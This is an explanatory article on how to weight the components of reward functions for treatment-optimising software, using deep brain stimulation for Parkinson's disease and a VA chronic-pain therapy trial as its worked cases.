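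### What a watch on one wrist can and can't detect

The tremor figure is the hardest of the three to inflate, because it covers the whole session and Mercado and colleagues found no clear effect of expectation on tremor. The software is also reasonably well validated. Powers and colleagues (2021), in *Smartwatch inertial sensors continuously monitor real-world motor fluctuations in Parkinson's disease*, developed and tested it with 343 patients, 225 of whom took part in a study lasting up to six months. The watch's measurements had a rank correlation of 0.80 with clinicians' ratings of tremor severity. When patients changed treatment, the watch recorded the change in symptoms that the clinician expected in 94% of those evaluated.

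A correlation of 0.80 is good, but it still allows a fair number of individual errors. These even out over weeks of wear, whereas in a ten-minute session a single wrong label can move the Duke figure by ten percentage points. Also, the validation was of tremor severity, but the Duke score uses only the share of time above a cutoff.

When the arm is moving too much for the software to classify a minute, the Duke formula in effect counts that minute as free of tremor. A patient made restless by stimulation could therefore seem to have less tremor than one sitting quietly.

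The larger problem is that the watch measures only tremor, and only in one arm. It can't detect tremor in the other hand or in the jaw, where participant 3 had it. Each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite side of the body, so a controller that set the two sides separately could save energy by reducing treatment for the side without the watch. If the grasp test used the hand with the watch, only the patient's rating would reflect worse symptoms on the other side.

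Strong stimulation can suppress tremor but cause other problems. Before his mood episodes at 17 and 18 months, the patient described by Coutinho and colleagues had several difficult programming visits because the voltage that controlled his tremor also caused dyskinesia. That voltage would score well if only tremor were measured. This would be fairly easy to fix, because the software that Powers and colleagues tested tracks both tremor and dyskinesia, but the Duke score doesn't use the dyskinesia measurements.

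The watch doesn't detect slurred speech or unsteady walking either, and a patient who sits through a session is unlikely to notice trouble walking. Some changes develop too slowly to show up in any session. *Mood Effects After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* describes how apathy can develop gradually after surgery when doctors cut back dopamine drugs, even if the patient no longer needs them for movement. The amplitude policy doesn't control the drugs, but a patient could sit still, shake very little and grasp quickly when asked, despite having lost interest in nearly everything.

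### Can the components check one another?

The best argument for combining the three measures is that they go wrong in different ways. A cheerful mood doesn't stop a hand from shaking, and a misclassified minute on the watch doesn't change how the patient feels. For random errors, this argument is sound. Suppose all three components measure the same benefit on the same scale, each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, the error in the total has a standard deviation of:

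√(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.61

The combined score is much more reliable than any one component, so a team choosing among similar policies is less likely to pick one that scored well by chance.

The gain shrinks if the errors have a common cause. For example, a patient's expectations can raise both the rating and the grasp speed. If the errors in these two measures have a correlation of 0.6, the figure rises from 0.61 to 0.72. Averaging over more sessions won't help if the patient expects the same thing every time.

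Random error is also easier to handle than a policy that inflates one component. Losses in the other components can reveal the inflation, but an additive score shows only the net change, so it still rises if the inflated gain is larger than those losses. The four invented sessions below are scored with the fixed scales used earlier (1 to 10 for the rating, 0 to 4 grasps per second, and 0% to 100% for tremor).

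| Session | Rating | Grasps per second | Tremor | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treatment | 6 | 2.5 | 10% | 65.9 |
| Slightly raised mood, worse movement | 7 | 2.0 | 40% | 60.8 |
| Greatly raised mood, worse movement | 9 | 2.0 | 40% | 71.9 |
| Hypomania, better movement | 9 | 2.8 | 5% | 85.7 |

The check works in the second session, where the patient is a little happier but the score falls because the sensors register more tremor and slower grasping. The third session has the same sensor readings but scores higher than ordinary treatment, because with these scales any mood effect worth more than about 1.9 rating points outweighs the damage. The sensors detect the problem in both sessions, but the exchange rate determines whether it affects the choice of policy.

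In the last session, the sensors have nothing to detect. Stimulation through the same contact can both improve movement and cause hypomania, as it did in many of Chen and colleagues' patients, so all three components can improve while the patient gambles or drives dangerously. The review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* reports both behaviours. Once someone notices the problem, doctors can usually deal with it by lowering the stimulation or moving it to a higher contact.

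In the published cases, the person who noticed the hypomania was often a relative. A relative's rating would be a useful check because the stimulation doesn't affect the relative's judgment, but adding it to the score might not be enough to rank the hypomanic session below ordinary treatment. Suppose the relative's rating makes up a quarter of a new score, the three existing components share the rest in their old proportions, and hypomania lowers the relative's rating from 7 to 2. The hypomanic session would still score higher, at 67.0 compared with 66.1 for ordinary treatment.

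## Choosing the weights: designers, patients or data

The weights in a treatment score can come from its designers, from the patient, or from data on what people preferred. To compare these approaches, this section uses an invented patient called Ruth, who has a tremor and slow movements and likes to sew. Her team is choosing among three remaining learned policies, which stimulate gently, moderately and strongly.

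Ruth's comfort rating covers only what the sensors don't measure, such as her speech, balance and mood, so that tremor isn't counted twice. Across her sessions so far, her rating has ranged from 4 to 8, her speed from 1.5 to 3.0 grasps per second, and her tremor from 40% to none. The scaled figures in brackets run from 0 (her worst) to 100 (her best).

| Policy | Comfort | Grasps per second | Tremor |
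|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 8 (100) | 1.8 (20) | 20% (50) |
| Middle | 7 (75) | 2.1 (40) | 12% (70) |
| Strong | 5 (25) | 2.7 (80) | 4% (90) |

With the Duke percentages, the gentle policy scores highest at 67.5 points, followed by the middle policy at 65.0 and the strong one at 55.0. Equal weights reverse the order, with the strong policy at 65.0, the middle one at 61.7 and the gentle one at 56.7.

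### The designers choose

Equal weights have a surprisingly good record. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies in which people and formulas predicted the same outcomes from the same information. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of them. The last column is for weights that researchers fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest.

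| What they predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did well as long as they had the right sign. For the Illinois grades they averaged 0.51.

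Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing which variables matter and in which direction, but bad at adding them up. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did. Fitted weights, however, pick up noise in small samples. Dawes suggests they need 15 to 20 observations per variable to beat equal weights, which would mean 45 to 60 sessions for a score with three components.

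He also points out that weights close to the best ones predict almost as well, a property known as a flat maximum. If this held for treatment scores, designers could stop worrying about the exact percentages. But it depends on how the components are correlated. Take two standardised measures, X and Y, with correlation r. The correlation between the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y is:

(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

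If r is 0.6, the two composites have a correlation of 0.95, so it hardly matters which one the designers use. The correlation falls to 0.80 if r is 0, to 0.38 if r is −0.6, and to 0 if r is −0.8.

Dawes notes that the result holds only when the measures are not negatively correlated, but choosing between treatments tends to produce negative correlations. Once a team has dropped every policy that another one beats on all measures, any remaining policy that is better than another on one measure is worse on at least one other. Among Ruth's remaining policies, the ones that improve her movement more leave her less comfortable, so which policy scores highest depends on the weights.

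Optimising a policy against the score makes errors in the weights more harmful. An admissions formula only ranks the people who apply, whereas training software searches for new policies that score well, so a small error in the weights can lead it to a policy that nobody would have proposed. There is also no later outcome, like a student's grades, that would show whether Ruth's weights were right.

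Equal weights can still settle a disagreement. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, which civil liberties groups opposed. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts score each bullet on three: stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones, and the city council accepted the bullet with the highest score. But the experts' scores for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave roughly two thirds of the total to what was nearly a single property.

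Designers of treatment software still mostly pick weights by hand. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, call the practice largely ad hoc and warn that small changes in weights can produce very different policies. In their alternative, a language model writes many candidate reward functions. Software then tests how well each one tracks survival, avoids relying on out-of-date readings and favours effective treatment at low doses. The software keeps the candidates that no other beats on all three tests, then picks the one closest to a perfect result.

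This still requires a way to compare distances on three different tests. On Ruth's scaled measures, the "closest to perfect" rule picks the middle policy and an equally weighted sum picks the strong one, even though both rules treat the three measures alike.

### Asking the patient about specific changes

Ruth could choose the weights herself using swing weighting, a method based on questions about specific changes. Asking her "how important is tremor?" won't help much, because the answer depends on how much tremor she has in mind.

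1. The clinician describes a session in which everything is at Ruth's worst: comfort at 4, 1.5 grasps per second, and tremor for 40% of the time.
2. Ruth picks the one measure she would most like to move to its best level. She picks tremor, because it stops her sewing, and the clinician gives that change 100 points.
3. She scores the other changes against it. Raising comfort from 4 to 8 gets 80 points, and raising grasp speed from 1.5 to 3.0 gets 20.
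4. The clinician divides by the total of 200. The weights are 50% for tremor, 40% for comfort and 10% for grasp speed.
5. The clinician turns the weights back into exchange rates and checks them with her. One comfort point is worth 8 percentage points of tremor, or 48 seconds of a ten-minute session. If that sounds wrong to Ruth, they revise the points.

With these weights the middle policy scores highest, with 69 points against 67 for the gentle policy and 63 for the strong one. So Duke's percentages, equal weights and Ruth's own weights each lead to a different choice of policy.

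The last step matters because the weights only make sense for the ranges in the description. If the clinician had described tremor falling from 20% to none, the change would be half as large, so Ruth should give it 50 points, which would keep the exchange rates the same. If she still gave it 100 because tremor is "the main thing", one comfort point would be worth only 4 percentage points of tremor instead of 8.

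Unlike the Duke percentages, swing weighting gives an exchange rate that Ruth can understand and correct. But she has to imagine sessions she may never have had, and her answers could depend on how she feels that day, so the clinic should probably repeat the questions on another visit. The method also assumes that the benefits of the components can be added together, which may be false for someone who can't benefit from faster hands until the tremor stops.

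### Choice experiments

People often find it easier to choose between two options than to assign points. The clinician could ask Ruth to choose between a session with comfort at 6 and 20% tremor and one with comfort at 7 and slightly more tremor, then keep raising the tremor in the second. If she switches to the first session when the second reaches 28%, her exchange rate is the same as before, 8 percentage points of tremor per comfort point.

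A discrete choice experiment does this with several features changing at once. Researchers assume that each option has a value V, the weighted sum of its features, and that people usually but not always choose the higher one:

probability of choosing option 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

If the two options have equal values, the probability of choosing option 1 is 50%. If option 1's value is higher by 1, the probability is 73%. The software estimates the weights that make people's actual choices most likely.

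Nishikawa, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *Patients' Preferences for Parkinson's Disease Pharmacotherapy*, ran such an experiment online with 207 members of a Japanese patient association. Each person answered 12 questions about which of two imaginary drugs they would add to their treatment. The drugs differed in how much they relieved symptoms, their risk of dyskinesia, their risk of other side effects, how patients took them and what they cost.

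Dyskinesia risk accounted for 38.1% of the total importance, symptom relief for 19.9% and other side effects for 17.6%. Patients would pay about twice as much to cut their risk of dyskinesia from 30% to 5% as to get a drug that reduced symptoms by 50% instead of 15%.

As with swing weighting, these percentages depend on the ranges in the questions, and they may also depend on who answers and when. *Involving Patients in Weighting Benefits and Harms of Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* reports nearly the opposite order. Its 192 patients cared more about a treatment's effect on balance and slowness than about dyskinesia, dizziness or drowsiness. Nishikawa and colleagues also mention a 2008 survey in which Japanese patients worried most about constipation and ranked dyskinesia eighth. Their own sample was fairly young and comfortable online, and some of the paper's authors worked for the drug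 company Eisai.

Their results can still help check whether a score has the right components. Dyskinesia, the feature that mattered most to these patients, is missing from the Duke score. When Nishikawa and colleagues asked which symptoms patients most wanted to improve, 80% chose slow or difficult movement, 44% stiffness and 42% pain, with tremor outside the top three.

For Ruth, the main limitation is that twelve choices give little information about one person's preferences. Researchers get stable weights by pooling many people's answers, so the result describes an average patient, or at best a type of patient.

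### Scoring the patient's own goals

Goal attainment scaling drops the assumption that everyone needs the same components. Each patient agrees a few goals with the team before treatment, and afterwards they score each goal from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2 (much better). According to the guide by Turner-Stokes, *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, the total is:

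score = 50 + 10 × Σ(wx) ÷ √(0.7 × Σ(w²) + 0.3 × (Σw)²)

Here x is the result for a goal, w is its weight, and Σ is the sum over all goals. The 0.3 is an assumed correlation between goals. A patient who meets every goal exactly scores 50. Weights are optional, and the usual method multiplies a goal's importance by its difficulty, each rated from 0 to 3. In the journal version, *Goal attainment scaling (GAS) in rehabilitation*, the patient rates importance and the therapist or team rates difficulty.

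Suppose Ruth tries each policy at home for a few weeks.

| Goal | Importance × difficulty | Gentle | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sew a hem by hand | 3 × 2 = 6 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Make a phone call without having to repeat herself | 3 × 1 = 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Button a coat within a minute | 1 × 3 = 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

For the strong policy, Σ(wx) is 6 − 3 + 3 = 6. The bottom of the fraction is √(0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 144) = 9, so the score is 50 + 60 ÷ 9 = 56.7. The middle policy gets 53.3 and the gentle one 43.3.

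The strong policy wins only because the difficulty ratings give the coat, which Ruth hardly cares about, as much weight as the phone calls, which she cares about a lot. If the weights are based on importance alone, the middle policy wins by 55.7 to 51.9. Turner-Stokes warns that difficulty weights can create a perverse bias, and recommends giving every goal a weight of 1, since weighted and unweighted scores usually agree closely. This agreement is another example of the flat maximum, and it offers the same limited protection when one patient has to choose. With weights of 1, Ruth's middle and strong policies tie.

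This method's main strength is that it includes things like sewing and phone calls in the score. The obvious way to inflate the score is to set easy goals. If Ruth's team had expected one level less on each goal, every policy would gain 13.3 points without any change in her life. Turner-Stokes suggests checking that the average across many patients stays near 50, which would reveal a habit of setting easy goals but not a single easy set. Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation*, add that the formula gives a false impression that the steps between levels are equal, a problem it shares with the 1-to-10 rating.

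The scores also arrive too slowly to train software that needs thousands of examples. They are better suited to a final choice between two or three policies.

### Learning from comparisons

Ruth could also compare whole sessions without being asked about weights. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) tried this with two patients in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*. A robotic handle measured forearm stiffness at different pulse frequencies, and after each change the patient said whether they preferred the current or previous setting, taking side effects into account. Eleven comparisons per patient were enough to estimate a preference curve.

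Each patient's stiffness was lowest at the highest frequency they could tolerate or the team tested, 155 pulses per second for one and 185 for the other. Their preferences peaked at 70 and 89, where they already had most of the benefit. Louie and colleagues think that subtle side effects, such as changes in mood or speech, may explain the gap. Two patients are too few to establish a general rule, but a controller trained only to reduce stiffness would have set the frequency well above what either of them preferred.

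Comparing policies can also narrow down the weights. Suppose Ruth prefers the middle policy to each of the others. If a weighted sum describes her preferences, comfort must have a weight below 44%, or the gentle policy would score higher. This rules out the Duke percentages. Her preference for the middle policy over the strong one rules out equal weights. Many weights still fit both answers, including the ones from her swing-weighting session.

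With enough data, software can learn a reward from comparisons without anyone choosing its components. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A reward based only on survival scores a patient who goes home dependent on dialysis the same as one who recovers fully, although the doctor's discharge summary usually records the difference.

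A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, used the summaries to score each hospital stay from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 were for deaths, 3 was for survival with very poor recovery, and 5 was for a good recovery. The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much information each summary gave about the sepsis treatment. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and they agreed with the model almost as closely as with one another (0.910 with the model and 0.917 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement).

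Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores. They trained a neural network to assign a reward to each four-hour step, based on the patient's condition and the doses, so that the better stay in each pair would have the higher total reward. Pairs counted for more when their scores were further apart and their summaries were more informative. A pair with scores of 5 and 2, and relevance of 0.9 and 0.8, had a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. With scores of 4 and 3 and the same relevance, the weight would have been 0.72.

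The final data covered 25,370 intensive care stays. The learned reward had a correlation of 0.48 with the number of days in the first week that patients were alive without organ support, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival, but it tracked deaths slightly less well. When the team shuffled the scores between patients before training, the correlations nearly vanished, so they depended on real information in the summaries.

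It is less clear whether the resulting policy would help patients. Tan and colleagues compared its recommendations with the treatment doctors had given. Patients whose treatment was closer to the policy's died less often and had more days without organ support, and the same pattern was weaker but present in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. But the policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, and patients who need little treatment generally do better, so those whose treatment matched the policy may have done better partly because they were healthier. The team adjusted for severity at the start and states that these are associations, not causal effects.

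One finding was that patients received more drugs and fluids the further doctors departed from the policy. This is close to automatic, because if a policy usually recommends low doses, most departures from it will be towards higher ones.

The designers' judgement still enters through the instructions for the language model, which rank a sudden death below a slow, expected one and any survival above any death. Some patients would disagree that surviving with permanent dependence on a machine is always better than dying. The summaries also record doctors' views of how things went, which may differ from the patients'.

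For Ruth, clinic notes would have an advantage over three sensors and a rating, because if her daughter noticed reckless spending, the doctor would probably write it down. However, Ruth has a few dozen sessions rather than 25,370 hospital stays, and a neural network trained on other people's notes doesn't give her an exchange rate she can inspect and reject.

### Treating every signal as evidence of one reward

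Ratings, comparisons and requests to stop a session all reveal something about what Ruth wants. Software can treat them all as noisy evidence of one hidden reward instead of giving each type of feedback a weight. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed this view in 2020, describing each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which people tend to choose whatever has a higher reward. Pressing a stop button, for instance, is a choice between stopping and continuing.

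Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, turned the idea into a practical training method. It rests on Bayes' rule:

p(reward | all feedback) ∝ p(reward) × p(ratings | reward) × p(comparisons | reward) × …

The left side is how plausible a particular reward function is, given everything people said and did. The right side is how plausible it was beforehand, multiplied by how likely each type of feedback would be if that function were correct. Each type has its own error model. Comparisons use the choice formula above, with an extra number for how consistent the person is. The model for stops makes an interruption more likely as poor actions accumulate.

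The model for ratings uses cutpoints, the levels of quality at which a person moves from one rating to the next. These can be unevenly spaced, so the steps on the rating scale don't have to be the same size. Suppose Ruth gives a 7 to anything between 1 and 3 on the hidden quality scale, but an 8 only between 3 and 3.5. With the random error that Baur and colleagues assume, a session with a true quality of 2 would get a 7 about 46% of the time and an 8 about 9% of the time.

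The method was tested on six simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid with traps or landing a spacecraft. On a scale where 100 means roughly as good as training on the true reward, combining four types of feedback scored between 93.5 and 100. In the grid with traps, it scored 95.3, while averaging four separately trained rewards scored 47.3. Some of the benefit of combining types came from having more feedback in total. With the total held fixed, a single informative type often beat a mixture in the grid tasks.

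The results also show how a wrong error model affects performance. When the simulated ratings were noisier than the software assumed, performance did not suffer in two of the grid tasks, because the other feedback compensated. Performance fell by at least half when the demonstrations, in which an expert shows what to do, were noisier than assumed, because the software then gave too much weight to its most influential source.

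Two noisy readings are enough to show how trust turns into weight. Suppose the watch reports that Ruth had tremor for 10% of a day, with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Her diary puts it at 25%, with a typical error of 6. If both errors follow a bell curve, the most likely true value t is the one that makes this sum smallest:

(10 − t)² ÷ 3² + (25 − t)² ÷ 6²

The combined estimate is 13%. Each reading's weight is proportional to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its error, so the watch gets 80% of the weight and the diary 20%. Nobody had to choose these weights, because they follow from the errors.

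Wu, White and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*. Their software learns from human ratings by predicting both a category and a number, and it weights each task by 1 ÷ (2λ²), where λ is the task's estimated uncertainty. In simulations, this usually beat fixed equal weights, though sometimes only slightly.

In these examples, all the signals measure the same thing. Suppose a designer instead applies the rule to Ruth's comfort and tremor, each on a scale from 0 to 100, with a typical error of 20 for comfort and 10 for tremor. Tremor gets 80% of the weight because the watch is more precise than the questionnaire. If the clinic buys a watch with half the error, tremor's share rises to 94%, and comfort counts for less even though Ruth's priorities haven't changed.

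A more precise measurement is more believable, but that doesn't make what it measures more important. If the weights depend on precision, taking more watch readings would raise the watch's weight, just as buying a better watch would. The experiments by Baur and colleagues can't reveal this problem because all their simulated feedback came from a single true reward.

A designer could avoid the mistake by keeping the measurement of outcomes separate from the choice of weights. The designer would use the watch and diary to estimate how much Ruth shook, the questionnaire to estimate her comfort, and only her choices between sessions to estimate how much comfort she would give up to shake less.

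### Testing how much the weights matter

However a team chooses its weights, it can check whether its conclusion depends on their exact values. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of how researchers test treatment policies, Zhao (2026) argues that this check should be "a primary analysis rather than a minor ablation". In Zhao's view, if small changes to the reward produce very different policies, there is a problem with the reward and the study has not identified a winning policy. Zhao also wants researchers to list every component of a reward, its scale and timing, and who took part in choosing it.

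The table does this for Ruth. The weights are in the order comfort, grasp speed, tremor.

| Weights | Gentle | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/25/25 (Duke) | **67.5** | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| 40/30/30 | 61.0 | **63.0** | 61.0 |
| Equal | 56.7 | 61.7 | **65.0** |
| 40/10/50 (Ruth) | 67.0 | **69.0** | 63.0 |

The gentle policy scores best when comfort has more than 44% of the weight, and the strong policy scores best when comfort has less than 37.5%, if grasp speed and tremor split the rest equally. By Zhao's standard, a paper that reported only the first row would not have shown that the gentle policy is best.

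However, counting how often the winning policy changes can exaggerate the problem. With Ruth's weights, the gentle policy is only 2 points behind the middle one, which is equivalent to a fifth of a comfort point, and she would barely notice the difference. The difference between the gentle and strong policies is much more serious, because her comfort is 8 under the gentle policy and 5 under the strong one.

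A more useful comparison is how much each policy could lose if the weights are wrong. Across the four rows, the middle policy is never more than 3.3 points behind the best policy, while the gentle policy is up to 8.3 points behind and the strong policy up to 12.5. A team that didn't know which row's weights to use could reasonably choose the middle policy.

Counting how many weightings favour each policy would mislead the team, because most of the possible weightings do not reflect the views of anyone in the clinic. Of all the possible ways to divide 100% between the three measures, about 60% favour the strong policy, 31% the gentle one and 9% the middle one.

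This test reorders three finished policies and takes minutes if the team has stored the components separately. A full test would retrain the software under each set of weights, because retraining might produce policies that aren't on Ruth's list. It should also vary the end points of the scales.

### One set of weights or one for each patient

The Duke team used the same percentages for patients with constant tremor and for one who had it only in episodes. Using the same weights for every patient has practical advantages. Everyone knows the weights in advance, so a team can't adjust them after seeing which policy did best. Shared weights are also less noisy than weights based on one person's answers to a dozen questions.

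Patients seem to want different things. Nishikawa and colleagues looked for groups in their data and found three. One group, which had more people who were working or driving and had shorter illnesses, cared most about avoiding dyskinesia. Another, with more advanced disease, put cost and symptom relief first. The groups had only 44 to 93 members each and the researchers did not test the differences statistically, so the exact division may not replicate. Still, averaging the groups' preferences could easily produce a set of priorities that no actual patient has.

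A clinic can start with common weights and move towards the patient's own as evidence builds up. Suppose patients on average give comfort 30% of the weight, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Ruth's first interview suggests 40%, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. Precision weighting combines the two into an estimate of 35%. After three interviews that average 40%, the estimate rises to 37.5%. Precision weighting is legitimate here because the patient average and the interviews are both evidence about the same quantity, the weight Ruth would give comfort if she thought it through.

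Individual weights make it harder to compare patients, though this doesn't matter when choosing Ruth's own treatment. A five-point gain would no longer mean the same improvement for Ruth as for her neighbour, so a trial that averaged their scores would also need to publish the separate measures.

### When the patient and the clinician disagree

The Denver researchers separated disagreements about goals from disagreements about facts. Policymakers decided what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts judged what each bullet would do. Similarly, Ruth's neurologist knows better than she does whether the gentle policy is likely to lead to falls in a year's time, but has no special knowledge of how many minutes of shaking Ruth should accept in return for clear speech.

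Rehabilitation teams have dealt with this for decades. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues note that patients may see no point in some clinically relevant goals, such as practising sitting balance before learning to move from bed to chair. They find that explaining the reason often helps. For long-term disability, they advise therapists to work towards the patient's goals even if they would have chosen others. If a patient's goal is unrealistic, both they and Turner-Stokes suggest putting it at +2 and a realistic goal at 0, so that nobody has to dismiss it.

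Stimulation can affect a patient's judgement, so if Ruth suddenly stops caring about tremor after a change in settings, the neurologist has good reason to return to the old setting and ask her again. If she gives the same answer there, on a different day, her view is much harder to explain as a side effect.

Ruth and the neurologist can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on the weights. If the neurologist prefers 30/10/60, the strong policy beats the middle one by only a point, 69.5 to 68.5, while by Ruth's weights it is 6 points worse, so the neurologist gives up very little by agreeing to the middle policy. If the neurologist preferred 20/40/40, the strong policy would lead by 73 to 59, and no calculation could satisfy them both. Provided that both policies are safe and Ruth understands what she is giving up, the choice should be hers, because she will live with the slurred speech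 or the shaking hand.

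## A chronic pain programme that rewarded step counts

A designer can avoid setting an exchange rate between measures by rewarding only one and letting the software use the others as information. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) planned to do this in a trial of therapy for chronic back pain, but by the time the trial ran, the reward included the patients' own reports.

### Choosing how much therapist time each patient gets

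Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for pain teaches skills such as relaxation, pacing and dealing with the fear of movement. The VA recommends ten weekly sessions of an hour each, but therapists are scarce, and some patients improve after one or two sessions. Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, set out a plan for software that would choose one of three options for each patient every week:

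- an hour-long phone call with a therapist
- a 15-minute call with a therapist
- a recorded message of two to five minutes, in which the therapist comments on the patient's week

An automated system phoned the patients every day. They used the keypad to enter the step count from their pedometer, a score from 0 to 10 for how well they had practised their skills, and an answer about how pain affected their functioning.

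The software was a contextual bandit. Unlike the simpler bandit that picked stimulation settings in simulated brains, it considers the patient's current state when it chooses. The algorithm, LinUCB, gives each option a score:

score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty of the prediction

The predicted reward is a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, with different weights for each option. The second term favours options that the software has rarely tried with similar patients, and the constant α sets how strongly. The software recommends the option with the highest score, observes the reward and updates that option's weights, so results from earlier patients shape the recommendations for later ones.

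It treats each week as a separate decision, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. If a patient learns a skill during a long call and the skill only helps a month later, the call gets no credit.

### Reward and state

The protocol used step counts as the reward. A patient's answers about skill practice and functioning were part of the state, which is the information the software has when it chooses a call. The answers could therefore change which call the patient got, but they did not affect whether the software counted the result as a success.

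In an invented example, many patients say pain interferes badly with their lives. After an hour-long call, their steps rise by 5% and their interference score falls by 3 points out of 10. After a recorded message, their steps rise by 6% and their interference score doesn't change. With steps as the only reward, the software uses these patients' answers to identify them and learns to send them the recorded message, even though their interference scores improve only after the call.

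Piette and colleagues give three reasons for choosing steps: they are an objective measure of physical function, therapy directly aims to increase them, and national guidelines count them as an outcome of pain therapy. They also warn in their protocol that patients' recollections can depend too much on recent experience and current mood. These problems also affect the Duke ratings.

The step counts were less objective than this suggests, because patients read the number off the pedometer and typed it in. The researchers planned to discard implausible jumps and treat them as missing data, and missing data would tend to keep a patient on the longer calls. A patient who enjoyed talking to the therapist could have got more calls by not reporting, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

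### The reward in the trial was a composite

The protocol left the question of a composite reward to an analysis after the trial. But the results paper, which the team published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022, describes a weekly score that already combined step counts with "the patient's experience of pain-related interference", as quoted in Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022). The details are in Gajane, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain*, a reanalysis of the trial data that Piette co-wrote:

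reward = change in steps (0 to 0.5) + pain interference (0 to 0.5) − cost of therapist time

Pain interference is the average of two answers about how much pain interfered that day with the patient's enjoyment of life and with their general activity. The penalty is 0.02 for a 15-minute call, 0.06 for a 45-minute call (which had replaced the hour-long one) and zero for a recorded message.

On both questions, 10 is the worst answer, so the team must have reversed the scale before adding it. The paper doesn't mention this reversal, the same omission as with tremor in the Duke score.

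The formula weighs therapist time against the benefit to the patient. Ten points of interference count for 0.5, so one point counts for 0.05. Each 15 minutes with a therapist deducts the equivalent of 0.4 interference points. For a 45-minute call to beat a recorded message, its expected benefit therefore has to be at least 1.2 interference points greater, or the equivalent in steps.

That is a lot to expect from one call. In a later VA trial with 764 patients, two entire courses of pain therapy differed by slightly less than one point on a similar interference scale, according to ReachMD. Gajane and colleagues warn that in an extreme case the cost term "could completely drive" the algorithm's decisions. Some of the saving in therapist time may therefore have come from the size of the cost term the designers chose, regardless of what the software learned about individual patients.

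The two interference answers also stayed in the state because the reward uses the level of interference, whereas it uses the change in steps. A patient with mild problems therefore earns a high reward after any kind of call. If recorded messages mostly went to such patients, the messages would look more effective than they were. With interference in the state, the software can compare patients who started the week in a similar condition.

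In a simulation of 50,000 patient interactions, Gajane and colleagues tested how useful different measurements were to the software. With all eight measurements, it failed to choose the best option 12.6% of the time for men and 12.0% for women. Without the two interference questions, this rose to 15.9% and 16.6%. Some loss was inevitable, because the simulation calculated its rewards from the same measurements. But removing those two answers also moved women's average reward from slightly above men's to slightly below it.

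### Less therapist time, similar or better results

The trial enrolled 278 VA patients with chronic back pain. Their average age was about 64, and 89% were men, according to the abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News. The software-guided group had 168 patients, and the comparison group was offered ten weekly 45-minute calls with a therapist.

The main outcome was disability at three months, measured on the Roland-Morris questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 24. The software-guided group did better by 0.72 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.06 points better to 0.62 points worse. The protocol had set the largest acceptable loss at 2 points, so a claim of non-inferiority was justified, unlike in the Duke comparison. At six months, the advantage was 1.24 points, with an interval from 2.48 points better to no difference.

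| | Software-guided | Ten 45-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
| Clinically meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |
| Completed all weekly sessions | 82% | 57% |

The team calculated that the software-guided programme needed 30% as much therapist time as the standard one, or about 135 minutes per patient instead of 450. But 43% of the comparison group didn't complete all their sessions, so therapists probably spent less than 450 minutes on the average patient. A safer summary is Piette's "less than half the therapist time", in the University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids*.

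One strength of the trial is that the disability questionnaire was not part of the reward. If the software had raised step counts or lowered interference scores without helping patients, the questionnaire results could have shown this. But the questionnaire is also a self-report, and it overlaps with the interference questions.

The trial can't show whether the learning or the choice of reward made any difference, because no group had the three kinds of session assigned at random. The patients might have done as well if everyone had received mostly recorded messages. The later VA trial makes this quite plausible. MIMS's *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain* describes its self-directed programme, which gave every patient weekly recorded feedback based on daily automated calls. These patients reported less pain interference than patients who had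 between 4 and 11 sessions with a clinician, and the difference remained after a year.

### Walking through a flare-up

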